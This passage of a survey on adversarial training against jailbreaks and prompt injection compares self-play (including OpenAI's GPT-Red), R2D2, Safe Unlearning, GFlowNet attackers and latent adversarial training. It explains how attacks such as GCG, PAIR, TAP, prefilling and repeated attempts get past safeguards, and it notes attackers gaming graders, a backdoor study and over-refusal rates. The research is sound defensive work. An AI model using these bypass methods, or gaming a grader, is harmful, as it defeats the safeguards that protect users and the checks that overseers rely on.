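The abstract reports improvements of up to 95 percent. This matches Llama's result on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 percent. The models also improved a great deal against disguised requests but remained vulnerable to them.

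They also remained vulnerable to attackers that adapt during the test. PAIR, which rewrites a request after each failure, succeeded against the 14B model 10.8 percent of the time, down from 21.8 percent. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent. Judges not used in training scored both tests, so the gains don't come only from fitting WildGuard.

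### How much the moving attacker contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed prompts, without an attacker. The table compares the two approaches on the 14B model, with and without additional ordinary training on harmless conversations. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask a model to play a character with no restrictions. The last column is the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following.

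| Training | WildJailbreak attacks (%) | DAN attacks (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary training | 50.5 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and ordinary training | 37.2 | 10.6 | 38.1 |

Self-play alone gave the best protection but made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Adding ordinary training restored its performance on those tasks, but made it somewhat less safe and removed self-play's advantage on DAN. The three other models that started with normal safety training showed the same pattern. With ordinary training included, self-play did better on WildJailbreak, and fixed prompts did very slightly better on DAN.

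WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds, so its attacks were probably closer to what the self-play attacker wrote. The defender trained on fixed prompts apparently saw only the undisguised seeds, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of seeing disguised attacks from the benefit of facing an attacker that keeps adapting. Training a defender against an attacker whose weights never change would have separated the two.

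Private reasoning reduced over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 85.2 percent of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 52.8 percent without private reasoning, and ordinary training raised the higher figure to 93.6 percent. Private reasoning made almost no difference to over-refusal in the 14B Qwen model.

### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge may become less reliable as attacks and replies change. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a judge along with the attacker and the defender. All three started from the same Qwen3 model, in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Like MART, the method updates the models in turn, but it uses reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues began with 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them, which gave 1,800 combinations.

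The judge sorts the defender's replies into unsafe ones, which earn −1, plain refusals, which earn 0, and safe and helpful replies, which earn 1. Suppose the defender attempts a helpful reply that turns out to be safe with probability q. Its average reward is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

On average, attempting a helpful reply scores higher than refusing whenever q, the probability that the reply is safe, is above one half. The scheme discourages needless refusals, but it also scores a chatbot that is unsafe a quarter of the time and helpful otherwise above one that always refuses. If the penalty for unsafe replies were −9, attempting a helpful reply would score higher than refusing only if the reply was safe more than 90 percent of the time.

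After ten rounds, attacks from the JailbreakBench collection succeeded against the 14B defender 4.6 percent of the time, down from 31.5 percent. On AIR-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the success rate fell from 13.9 to 4.4 percent. The defender's scores on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions hardly changed. Tan and colleagues did not report a test of over-refusal. All their starting requests were harmful, so only the reward scheme discouraged over-refusal.

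The 14B attacker improved too. Over 16 rounds, its success rate against a Qwen3 8B model outside the training loop rose from 21.8 to 67.8 percent, as judged by GPT-5.2.

The judge learned from labels that several other models chose by majority vote, so the loop still depended on outside judges. On 3,000 test replies, accuracy rose from 97.0 to 98.2 percent for the 14B judge, from 54.9 to 64.3 percent for the 8B judge, and from 48.2 to 56.2 percent for the 4B judge. The test was probably easier than real use because it kept only replies on which two labeling methods agreed. The smaller judges therefore misclassified many of the replies they were rewarding, but the smaller defenders still became safer on the public tests.

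### Attackers that stop exploring

An attacker trained against a fixed chatbot can settle on one successful question, as Gopher did with questions about invisibility. If the chatbot keeps learning too, it learns to resist that question, and the attacker gets less reward for repeating it.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training attackers with and without retraining the other two models, and with and without a penalty for attacks that resemble earlier successes. A diversity score of 0 means all the attacks are nearly the same. The last two columns give success rates against a model with weak defenses and a model with strong defenses.

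| Other models retrained | Penalty for similarity | Diversity | Success on Nemotron Nano 8B (%) | Success on Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Retraining the other models increased diversity more than the penalty did. The attacker trained without either had the highest success rate against the weak model but almost never succeeded against the strong one. An attacker can therefore have a high success rate just because it has found one weakness in one chatbot.

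Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. GPT-4o classified 86.3 percent of the attacks as using the same tactic, whatever seed the attacker started from. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

### Attacks that break the rules

An attacker can also earn reward without exposing a real fault. For example, it might turn a harmless seed into a harmful request, which the chatbot correctly refuses. A program that still treated the message as harmless would penalize the refusal, teaching the chatbot to answer harmful requests. Treating a harmless message as harmful would teach it to refuse harmless requests.

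Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by having the judge label the rewritten message instead of relying on the seed's label. They also reward the attacker when the two labels match, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless messages balanced. Even with this reward, only about 60 percent of the rewrites stayed faithful to their seeds when the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Tan and colleagues likewise reward the attacker only for rewrites that another language model judges to have kept the original request's meaning and purpose.

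A zero-sum game rewards the attacker for anything that lowers the chatbot's score, including a message that nobody could answer well. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains the two models together in a game that is not zero-sum, so the attacker's reward need not be the opposite of the chatbot's. The rewards come from comparing pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one separately.

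### GPT-Red

The largest test of self-play so far comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as the company used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red mainly practices prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions meant to hijack it. The attacker may hide them in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task, or enter them directly as a user to override the developer's instructions. The harm is usually an action, such as sending private data to a stranger, rather than an insult. The same method of training attacker and defender could apply to offensive replies, but the results may not carry over.

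One step of the self-play works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may write and a goal for the attack.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules, for instance that it changes only the permitted text. An invalid attack earns 0.
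4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender cannot win by refusing everything, because it has to finish its task. But the validity checks miss some false successes. In some of the simpler tasks, attackers learned to exploit ambiguous instructions so that an automatic grader marked a reasonable reply as a violation.

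In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including models that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker has to probe each one for its own weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, many of the attacks it found for one defender did not work on the others.

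They also ran the comparison missing from the study by Liu and colleagues. They trained a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender, separately against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned during training. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct prompt injection. This is better evidence that the attacker's adaptation itself helps.

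### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. For the main tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and all coding-agent tasks. On these held-out sets, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50 percent and reached 89 percent on the best one. Many of the hardest attacks evidently still worked, although errors in the labels and rewards make a perfect score impossible on some sets.

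In a separate held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked several models in scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. It could test and revise its attacks against each model. On average, less than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, and a higher share succeeded against every earlier model tested.

This was a demanding test because the attacker could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 in the next round of the loop might well succeed more often. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. Those attacks were aimed at older models, so they are a weaker test.

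Attacks that elicit offensive replies are closest to the paper's third category, content-policy jailbreaks, which try to get a model to write something it should refuse. In these tasks, the attacker's reward depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to translate or rephrase it. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. The paper's example subjects include self-harm, illicit advice and dangerous weapons, but not insults. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training in this area, and they report no jailbreak results for GPT-5.6.

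They also say they measured over-refusal but give no figure for it. OpenAI trained the attacker and the defender and ran all of these tests itself.

### Forgetting old defenses

The loop can also undo earlier progress, as in the example where fixing the fault in one subject brought it back in another. Once the attacker moves on to new attacks, the chatbot no longer trains against the old ones. If it loses its resistance to them, the two models can cycle through the same attacks and defenses, and the success rate in training may not show this.

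MART seems vulnerable to this problem because the chatbot trains in each round only on answers from that round. Its violation rates on the two fixed sets fell in every round, which is evidence against widespread forgetting, but a particular fault could return even while the average falls. Liu and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original version, which protects its general abilities but not the defenses it has learned since.

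Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of their attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had not forgotten how to beat earlier defenders. The closest evidence on whether the defender forgets is that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks from past training runs much better than GPT-5.1 did, but GPT-5.1 had never trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. Comparing GPT-5.6 with the versions in between would be more likely to show whether some defenses had weakened after the models learned them.

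A developer can check for forgetting by saving the attacks from every round and replaying all of them against each new version. The saved attacks can also serve as training examples. *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses self-play, again with one model in both roles, and adds experience replay, which means storing earlier episodes and training on them again.

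## Whether the gains hold against attacks not used in training

Replaying saved attacks can show whether a chatbot has lost an old defense, but not how it will respond to attacks nobody has tried yet. Many papers on chatbot repair report that their repairs generalize to new attacks, but their tests vary greatly in difficulty, so similar percentages can mean very different things.

### Kinds of held-out attack

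Suppose developers have trained a chatbot to respond politely to questions about being invisible. The easiest test is a new batch of these questions from the same attacker model. Developers could also run the same search but look for insults that did not appear in the training data. They could change the subject to embarrassing moments, change the method of attack, for instance by adding a trigger phrase, ask the questions late in a long conversation, or translate them into another language. The hardest test is an attacker that can study the retrained chatbot and adapt its methods to it.

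Khalatbari and colleagues used the easiest kind of test. They object that earlier methods generalize poorly to unfamiliar toxic messages, but they trained their own chatbot on 5,080 of the BAD conversations and tested it on 191 others from the same collection. *SafeLLM* (2025) reports that its method, which makes models unlearn harmful replies, led to lower attack success rates than several rival methods, but its test uses the same categories of jailbreak prompts as its training.

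Other studies changed more between training and testing. He and Glass kept the search but changed the target sentences. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, kept half of their harmful requests out of training and tested the model on them with several kinds of attack. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the set of harmful requests of the same name, reports how a model trained against one attack method did against more than a dozen others. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models without searching for attack text, so every attack in their test was new.

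The results also depend on whether the attacker can search for new attacks on the repaired model or only replay attacks designed for the old one. Old attacks can stop working after any change to the weights, as the experiments on transferring suffixes between models showed. The table lists one result from each of the main studies. Unless otherwise noted, the last two columns give the attack success rate as a percentage of attacks or targets.

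| Study | What was new in the test | Attacker could search the repaired model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalatbari and colleagues | Other conversations from BAD | No | 3.13 (toxicity) | 0.61 (toxicity) |
| He and Glass, Ubuntu | Target sentences | Yes | 12.6 | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues, change of subject | Conversations with human attackers | For a third of the conversations | 45 | 21.7 |
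| Ge and colleagues | Prompts from a retrained attacker | Yes | 29.7 (round 1) | 10.2 (round 4) |
| Diao and colleagues | Another program's attacks | No | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| *Learning diverse attacks* | Another attacker's prompts | No | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| *HarmBench* | Attack method (PAIR) | Yes | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unlearning | Requests and attack method (GCG) | Yes | 73 | 4 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Attack method (PAIR) | Yes | 8.9 | 3.3 |
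| Liu and colleagues, self-play | Attacks over several turns | Yes | 76 | 66 |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red | Scenarios | Yes | – | Under 4 |

The rows use different models, judges and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. Two of the smallest improvements came when attackers used a method not used in training and could search for attacks that worked on the repaired model. But attackers had the same advantages in the unlearning test, and their success rate still fell from 73 to 4 percent. None of the tests used a language that developers had left out of training.

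Fixed collections of attacks also become easier for models to resist over time. Diao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on four sets of harmful requests written by people, and at most 3.1 percent of the requests in any set drew a harmful reply. When asked only to judge the requests, GPT-4o recognized at least 99.4 percent of them as risky. Yet 82 percent of the requests in AutoRed-Hard succeeded, partly because they were selected for difficulty. Diao and colleagues also point out that public test sets can end up in the training data of later models, in which case a low success rate would partly reflect familiarity with the test.

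### A model trained against one kind of attack

The method in *HarmBench* is called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It trains a model against suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then tests them, much as the search for universal triggers does. Finding one suffix from scratch takes about 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and continues to improve them as the model changes:

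1. The program draws eight attacks from the pool. Each consists of an input x and a harmful target string t.
2. It runs five steps of GCG on each input to make the target more likely under the current weights.
3. It updates the model to reduce the loss −log(1 − P(t | x)) − log P(s | x) + L_SFT, where s is a fixed refusal and L_SFT is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets 20 percent of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

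The first term of the loss is an unlikelihood penalty on the whole target string, and the second trains the model to give a safe response instead. An unlikelihood penalty weakens as its target becomes less likely, but here the search keeps making the target more likely again, so the penalty stays active.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base model but had no training to avoid harmful replies. The table gives the attack success rate, here the percentage of test attacks that led the model to attempt the harmful task.

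| Attack | How it works | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Universal trigger | Searches for a phrase that works on many inputs | 62.3 | 0.0 |
| Zero-shot | A language model writes attacks without feedback | 60.0 | 7.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | People wrote the wording in advance | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | Searches for natural-looking jailbreak prompts | 75.0 | 17.0 |
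| Stochastic few-shot | A language model imitates its best earlier attacks | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after each failure | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | As PAIR, but follows several lines of attack at once | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 helped against every attack, but much less against those that least resembled GCG. The contrast is sharper on requests with no accompanying document or copyrighted text. The model trained with R2D2 complied with 1 percent of these in their original wording, none after GCG added a suffix, and 76.5 percent after TAP reworded them.

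One possible reason is that the model learned surface features of the training attacks. A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in place and adds a string of odd tokens, so the model can succeed in training by recognizing either part. PAIR and TAP change the request and add no odd tokens. Feedback from the repaired model probably helped these attacks, but it can't fully explain their success, because TAP prompts carried over from another model still succeeded 54.3 percent of the time.

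The low GCG rates also reflect a failure of the search itself. The researchers plotted the loss that GCG was trying to reduce, and it never reached a low value on the repaired model. GCG's success rate on the plainest requests fell from 90.5 percent to zero, even though TAP found inputs that worked for most of them. He and Glass's hit rate of zero on Ubuntu calls for similar caution, since they tested the repair only with the search that had supplied the training pairs.

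In the worst case, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that a search can find, may strengthen the model's harmful response to an attack the search can't find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, in this case a sign that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor instead of removing it.

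### When only the start of the reply changes

A repair can also be narrow because it changes little more than the first words of a reply. Suppose a chatbot opens its answer to a provocation with an apology 30 percent of the time and with "well, you" the other 70 percent. After "well, you" it insults the user 95 percent of the time, so the overall chance of an insult is 66.5 percent. If training raises the chance of an apology to 99 percent and changes nothing else, the chance of an insult falls below 1 percent. But an attacker who can make the reply begin with "well, you" will still get an insult 95 percent of the time.

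Researchers test whether the gains hold against new attacks with prefilling, which forces a model to begin its reply with chosen words. Zhang and colleagues used it as one of their attacks when comparing safe-response substitution with unlearning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o wrote a refusal for each request, and a model without safety training wrote a harmful reply. The training data also included 1,000 harmless conversations.

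One version of each model was trained on the refusals and harmless conversations with the ordinary loss. Safe Unlearning did the same but added a penalty on the harmful replies. This penalty is a version of the bounded loss from *Negative Preference Optimization*, and it weakens as a reply becomes less likely. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a penalty to training on safe replies, but doesn't test a penalty alone.

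The attacks in the table used 100 other requests from the same collection. Each pair of figures gives the success rate for Llama, then Mistral. The last row gives the percentage of 250 harmless but dangerous-looking requests from XSTest that each model refused.

| Test | No safety training added | Safe replies | Safe replies and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in its original wording | 25 / 67 | 17 / 34 | 0 / 1 |
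| Jailbreak prompts written by people | 67.8 / 74.2 | 54.3 / 27.3 | 0.8 / 1.7 |
| AutoDAN | 91 / 94 | 78 / 77 | 1 / 4 |
| GCG | 73 / 87 | 68 / 84 | 4 / 5 |
| PAIR | 80 / 73 | 69 / 65 | 15 / 26 |
| Prefilling | 87 / 92 | 88 / 85 | 0 / 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.0 / 2.8 | 4.4 / 5.6 | 29.6 / 7.2 |

Training on safe replies gave some protection against requests in their original wording, but almost none against GCG and prefilling. Adding the penalty cut the success rate of every attack except PAIR to 5 percent or less. The models in the first column had trained on the harmless conversations, which may have weakened their original tendency to refuse, so attacks probably succeed against them more often than against the released models.

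The difference between the two losses may explain the prefilling results. Training on a refusal adjusts the probability of each of its words, given the refusal's earlier words, so it does not train the model on what to do after a harmful opening. The penalty applies to each word of the harmful reply, given the harmful words before it, which is the situation that prefilling creates.

Perplexity on harmful replies to the unseen requests fits this account. For Llama, it was 1.71 without added safety training and 1.74 after training on safe replies. Over 200 tokens, that difference makes a reply about 33 times less likely, which a single unlikely word at the start could explain. After Safe Unlearning, perplexity was about 590,000, so the average word had become very unlikely.

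A DPO loss can have the same effect as the penalty, depending on β. A smaller β lets training push the probabilities of the safe and harmful replies further apart. With a small β, every attack on Llama except PAIR succeeded on 2 percent or less of unseen requests. With a larger β, GCG succeeded 34 percent of the time and PAIR 48 percent. The model refused 35.6 percent of the harmless XSTest requests with the smaller β and 8.8 percent with the larger one. Greater robustness did not always come with more over-refusal, though. Circuit Breaker, which changes the model's internal representation of harmful replies, held the success rate of every attack on Llama to 7 percent or less, and the model refused only 5.2 percent of the harmless requests.

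### Why a repair can spread

Penalizing 100 harmful replies also protected the models on 100 other requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent harmful text. They took Llama's internal activity at the last token of each request or reply and projected it onto two dimensions. Adding a jailbreak prompt moved a harmful request far from its original position, which may be why a model that has learned to refuse the plain request fails to recognize the disguised one. Harmful replies to different requests stayed close together and apart from harmless replies, so a penalty on some of them could affect the others.

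Changes in the probabilities of individual words support this explanation. In a harmful reply to an unseen request, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The word "here", which opens many harmful lists of instructions, kept a probability of 0.93 at the start of an answer about business etiquette. The model had evidently learned to avoid certain words in harmful contexts but not elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the unlearned material, Llama still gave useful answers to 97 and Mistral to 99.

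The repair spread partly because harmful replies to different requests share stock openings and often the same steps, such as using a false identity, so some of the "unseen" replies contained phrases that the training had already penalized. A two-dimensional projection of the representations can distort distances, and it shows only that similar replies lie near each other, not that their closeness caused the repair to spread. Changing the representations and measuring the effect on transfer would test this more directly.

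The explanation also suggests that insults may be harder to remove than instructions. Instructions for a given crime have to include certain steps, but there are many ways to demean a group of people. When PAIR succeeded against the unlearned models, the request was often open-ended, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Zhang and colleagues also ran GCG against the unlearned Llama with 240 requests from AIR-Bench, 15 in each of 16 categories. Unlearning often failed in categories that included hate and toxicity, discrimination, and harm to children. Zhang and colleagues describe most of these failures as subtle harms that do not depend on specific knowledge. A chatbot's insults to its users are probably more like these failures than like the dangerous instructions that unlearning removed so well.

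### Training on varied attacks

The R2D2 results suggest that developers should train on several kinds of attack. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* tries to get the variety from a single attacker model. It trains GPT-2 as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each message with a probability proportional to its reward instead of looking for the message with the highest reward. In the study's main setting, the reward is

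R(x) = P_ref(x) exp((1/β) E_y [log r(x, y)])

where P_ref(x) is the probability of message x under the starting model, r is the classifier's probability that the exchange is toxic, and E_y is the average over the chatbot's replies. With β at 0.1, a message whose exchanges always score 0.9 has about 360 times the reward of an equally natural message that scores 0.5. Training minimizes

(log [Z π(x) / R(x)])²

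where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and Z is a constant that it learns. If this loss is zero for every message, then π(x) equals R(x)/Z, as intended.

This ideal attacker has the same form as the one under the KL penalty in the Gopher experiments, but in practice the training explores differently. The program also learns from stored messages and varies how randomly the attacker samples, which makes the attacker less likely to settle on one successful question. In a second stage, the program collects all the messages that scored well for both toxicity and naturalness and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on them with the ordinary loss. Each collected message counts equally, so the highest scorers no longer dominate the training.

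The method does not fully solve the problem of repetition. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes GFlowNets as prone to unstable training and collapse, especially when the reward is noisy. Its version compares messages in pairs, so it does not need to estimate Z, which is the same for every message. It also ignores some of the unreliable rewards and adds a term that keeps the attacker from drifting into gibberish.

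The researchers behind the original method tested the attacks as training material, using 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers. They told Gemma-2b-it, a chatbot with about 2 billion weights, to refuse each prompt, and then trained a separate copy of the chatbot on each set of prompts and refusals. They then tested each copy on the prompts from every attacker. The table gives the percentage of exchanges that Llama Guard classified as toxic, averaged over five runs.

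| Attacks used to train the chatbot | Fine-tuned attacker | Few-shot attacker | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GFlowNet, first stage | GFlowNet, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 18.3 | 98.5 | 11.6 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 0.5 | 18.5 | 0 | 11.9 | 92.3 |
| Few-shot attacker | 0.5 | 15.2 | 0 | 10.8 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 17.2 | 0 | 11.1 | 81.1 |
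| GFlowNet, first stage | 0.5 | 17.7 | 0 | 11.1 | 88.1 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 0.02 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Only the chatbot trained on attacks from the full method resisted every attacker. The others still gave toxic replies to more than 80 percent of that method's prompts. The chatbot's resistance to attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods, which the paper emphasizes, is the least informative part of the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning had produced nearly identical prompts, which every version of the chatbot learned to refuse. Another attacker, trained with a novelty reward, had never succeeded against Gemma even before this training, so its zero success rate afterward is not evidence that the training helped. The few-shot attacks are a better test because they came from an unrelated method and most of the other training sets barely reduced their success.

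The table also suggests that a useful training set needs many successful attacks that differ from each other. Training on the attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning, which nearly always succeeded but were all alike, did not protect the chatbot against the full method. Neither did training on those from the first GFlowNet stage, which were varied but seldom succeeded. Of the 1,024 prompts in each set, about 120 from the first stage would have drawn a toxic reply, compared with about 870 from the full method.

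The researchers did not train a new attacker against the repaired chatbot, so these results give little evidence of how well it would resist one. Llama Guard had also supplied the reward for the attackers. Scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed after the repair, but none of these tests measures over-refusal.

### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

Another approach changes the chatbot's internal numbers directly instead of searching for text. When He and Glass did this to the embeddings of a message, the results usually matched no real words, so nobody could type them. This matters much less for training, because a chatbot that resists every small change to its internal numbers also resists any typed message that causes one of those changes.

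Sheshadri and colleagues apply this idea to the hidden states inside the network. Let f be the part of the model that turns a message x into hidden states, and g the part that turns these into a reply. For each message there is a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimizes

L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where L is the ordinary training loss and δ cannot be longer than a fixed limit. The model then trains to give y instead of ỹ while the change is in place. This is called latent adversarial training. In practice, the program changes the hidden states at four layers, and only at the positions of the user's message.

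As a simplified example, suppose the chance of an insult is σ(4h − 4), where h is a single hidden number and σ is the function used in the DPO loss. A harmless message has h = 0 and a 1.8 percent chance of drawing an insult. An attacker who can shift h by up to 0.5 can raise this to 11.9 percent. Training against that shift lowers the chance of an insult throughout the range from 0 to 0.5, including for messages that no search has found. A message that moves h to 2 is outside that range, so the training is not guaranteed to work against it.

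Sheshadri and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat and also tried the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On both models, they compared refusal training with a version that also changed the embeddings and hidden states. The refusal training penalized harmful replies and trained the model on harmless ones. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3 in percent, averaged over three runs for the trained versions.

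| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With changes to embeddings and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The internal changes worked better than refusal training against every attack that still succeeded. The difference matters most for PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training than before. PAIR had also been among the attacks that R2D2 did least to stop. This supports the idea that changes inside the network can stand in for many kinds of attack, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the embeddings and how much from the hidden states.

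Latent adversarial training also takes much less compute than training on searched text. It uses gradients to find a harmful change in the hidden states directly, whereas GCG has to test many candidate tokens one by one. In the main experiment, on Llama 2, it took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap between the two adversarial methods was smaller in processor time, where R2D2 used about 36 times as many hours.

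Llama 3 lost some general ability, with its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, falling from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. It still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. The attack success rates may be too high. They were judged by StrongREJECT, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from a manual check that in some cases more than half of its flags were false alarms. The same team also found ways, by hand, to prompt the repaired Llama 3 that got past its training. All six attacks in the table were standard methods, and none had been redesigned for this defense.

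### Attackers that adapt to the repair

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to the design of each defense. The attacks relied on gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration, and each used considerable computing resources. The attack success rate was above 90 percent for most of the defenses, although the original tests of most of these defenses had found rates near zero.

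The original tests had used either fixed collections of attacks or weak searches that were not tailored to the defense. So a near-zero success rate for a standard version of GCG or PAIR, like several in this section, is not strong evidence that a chatbot would withstand a determined attacker. A fixed test can still estimate how a chatbot will respond to known attacks, which may be most of the attacks it receives, but it provides little evidence about whether someone could find a new one.

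Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can benefit from trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a repair has cut p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10 percent to 1 percent. For someone who makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success has fallen only from almost 100 percent to 63 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent, p would have to be about one in 10,000.

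Studies need to report how many attempts each attacker made and whether one success was enough to count the attack as successful. GPT-Red's success rate of under 4 percent against GPT-5.6 is for single attempts. If each attempt had a 4 percent chance of success, an attacker making 25 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If 1 percent of requests always work and the rest never do, trying a randomly chosen request 100 times still gives only a 1 percent chance of success. Whenever some requests are easier than others, repeating one request succeeds less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who changes the request after each failure can succeed more often than that, possibly even more often than predicted.

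A measured rate of zero has a similar limitation. Several of the zeros in the unlearning experiment come from 100 requests each. If the true success rate were 3 percent, a test of that size would still find no successes about one time in 20, and an attacker who made another 100 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.
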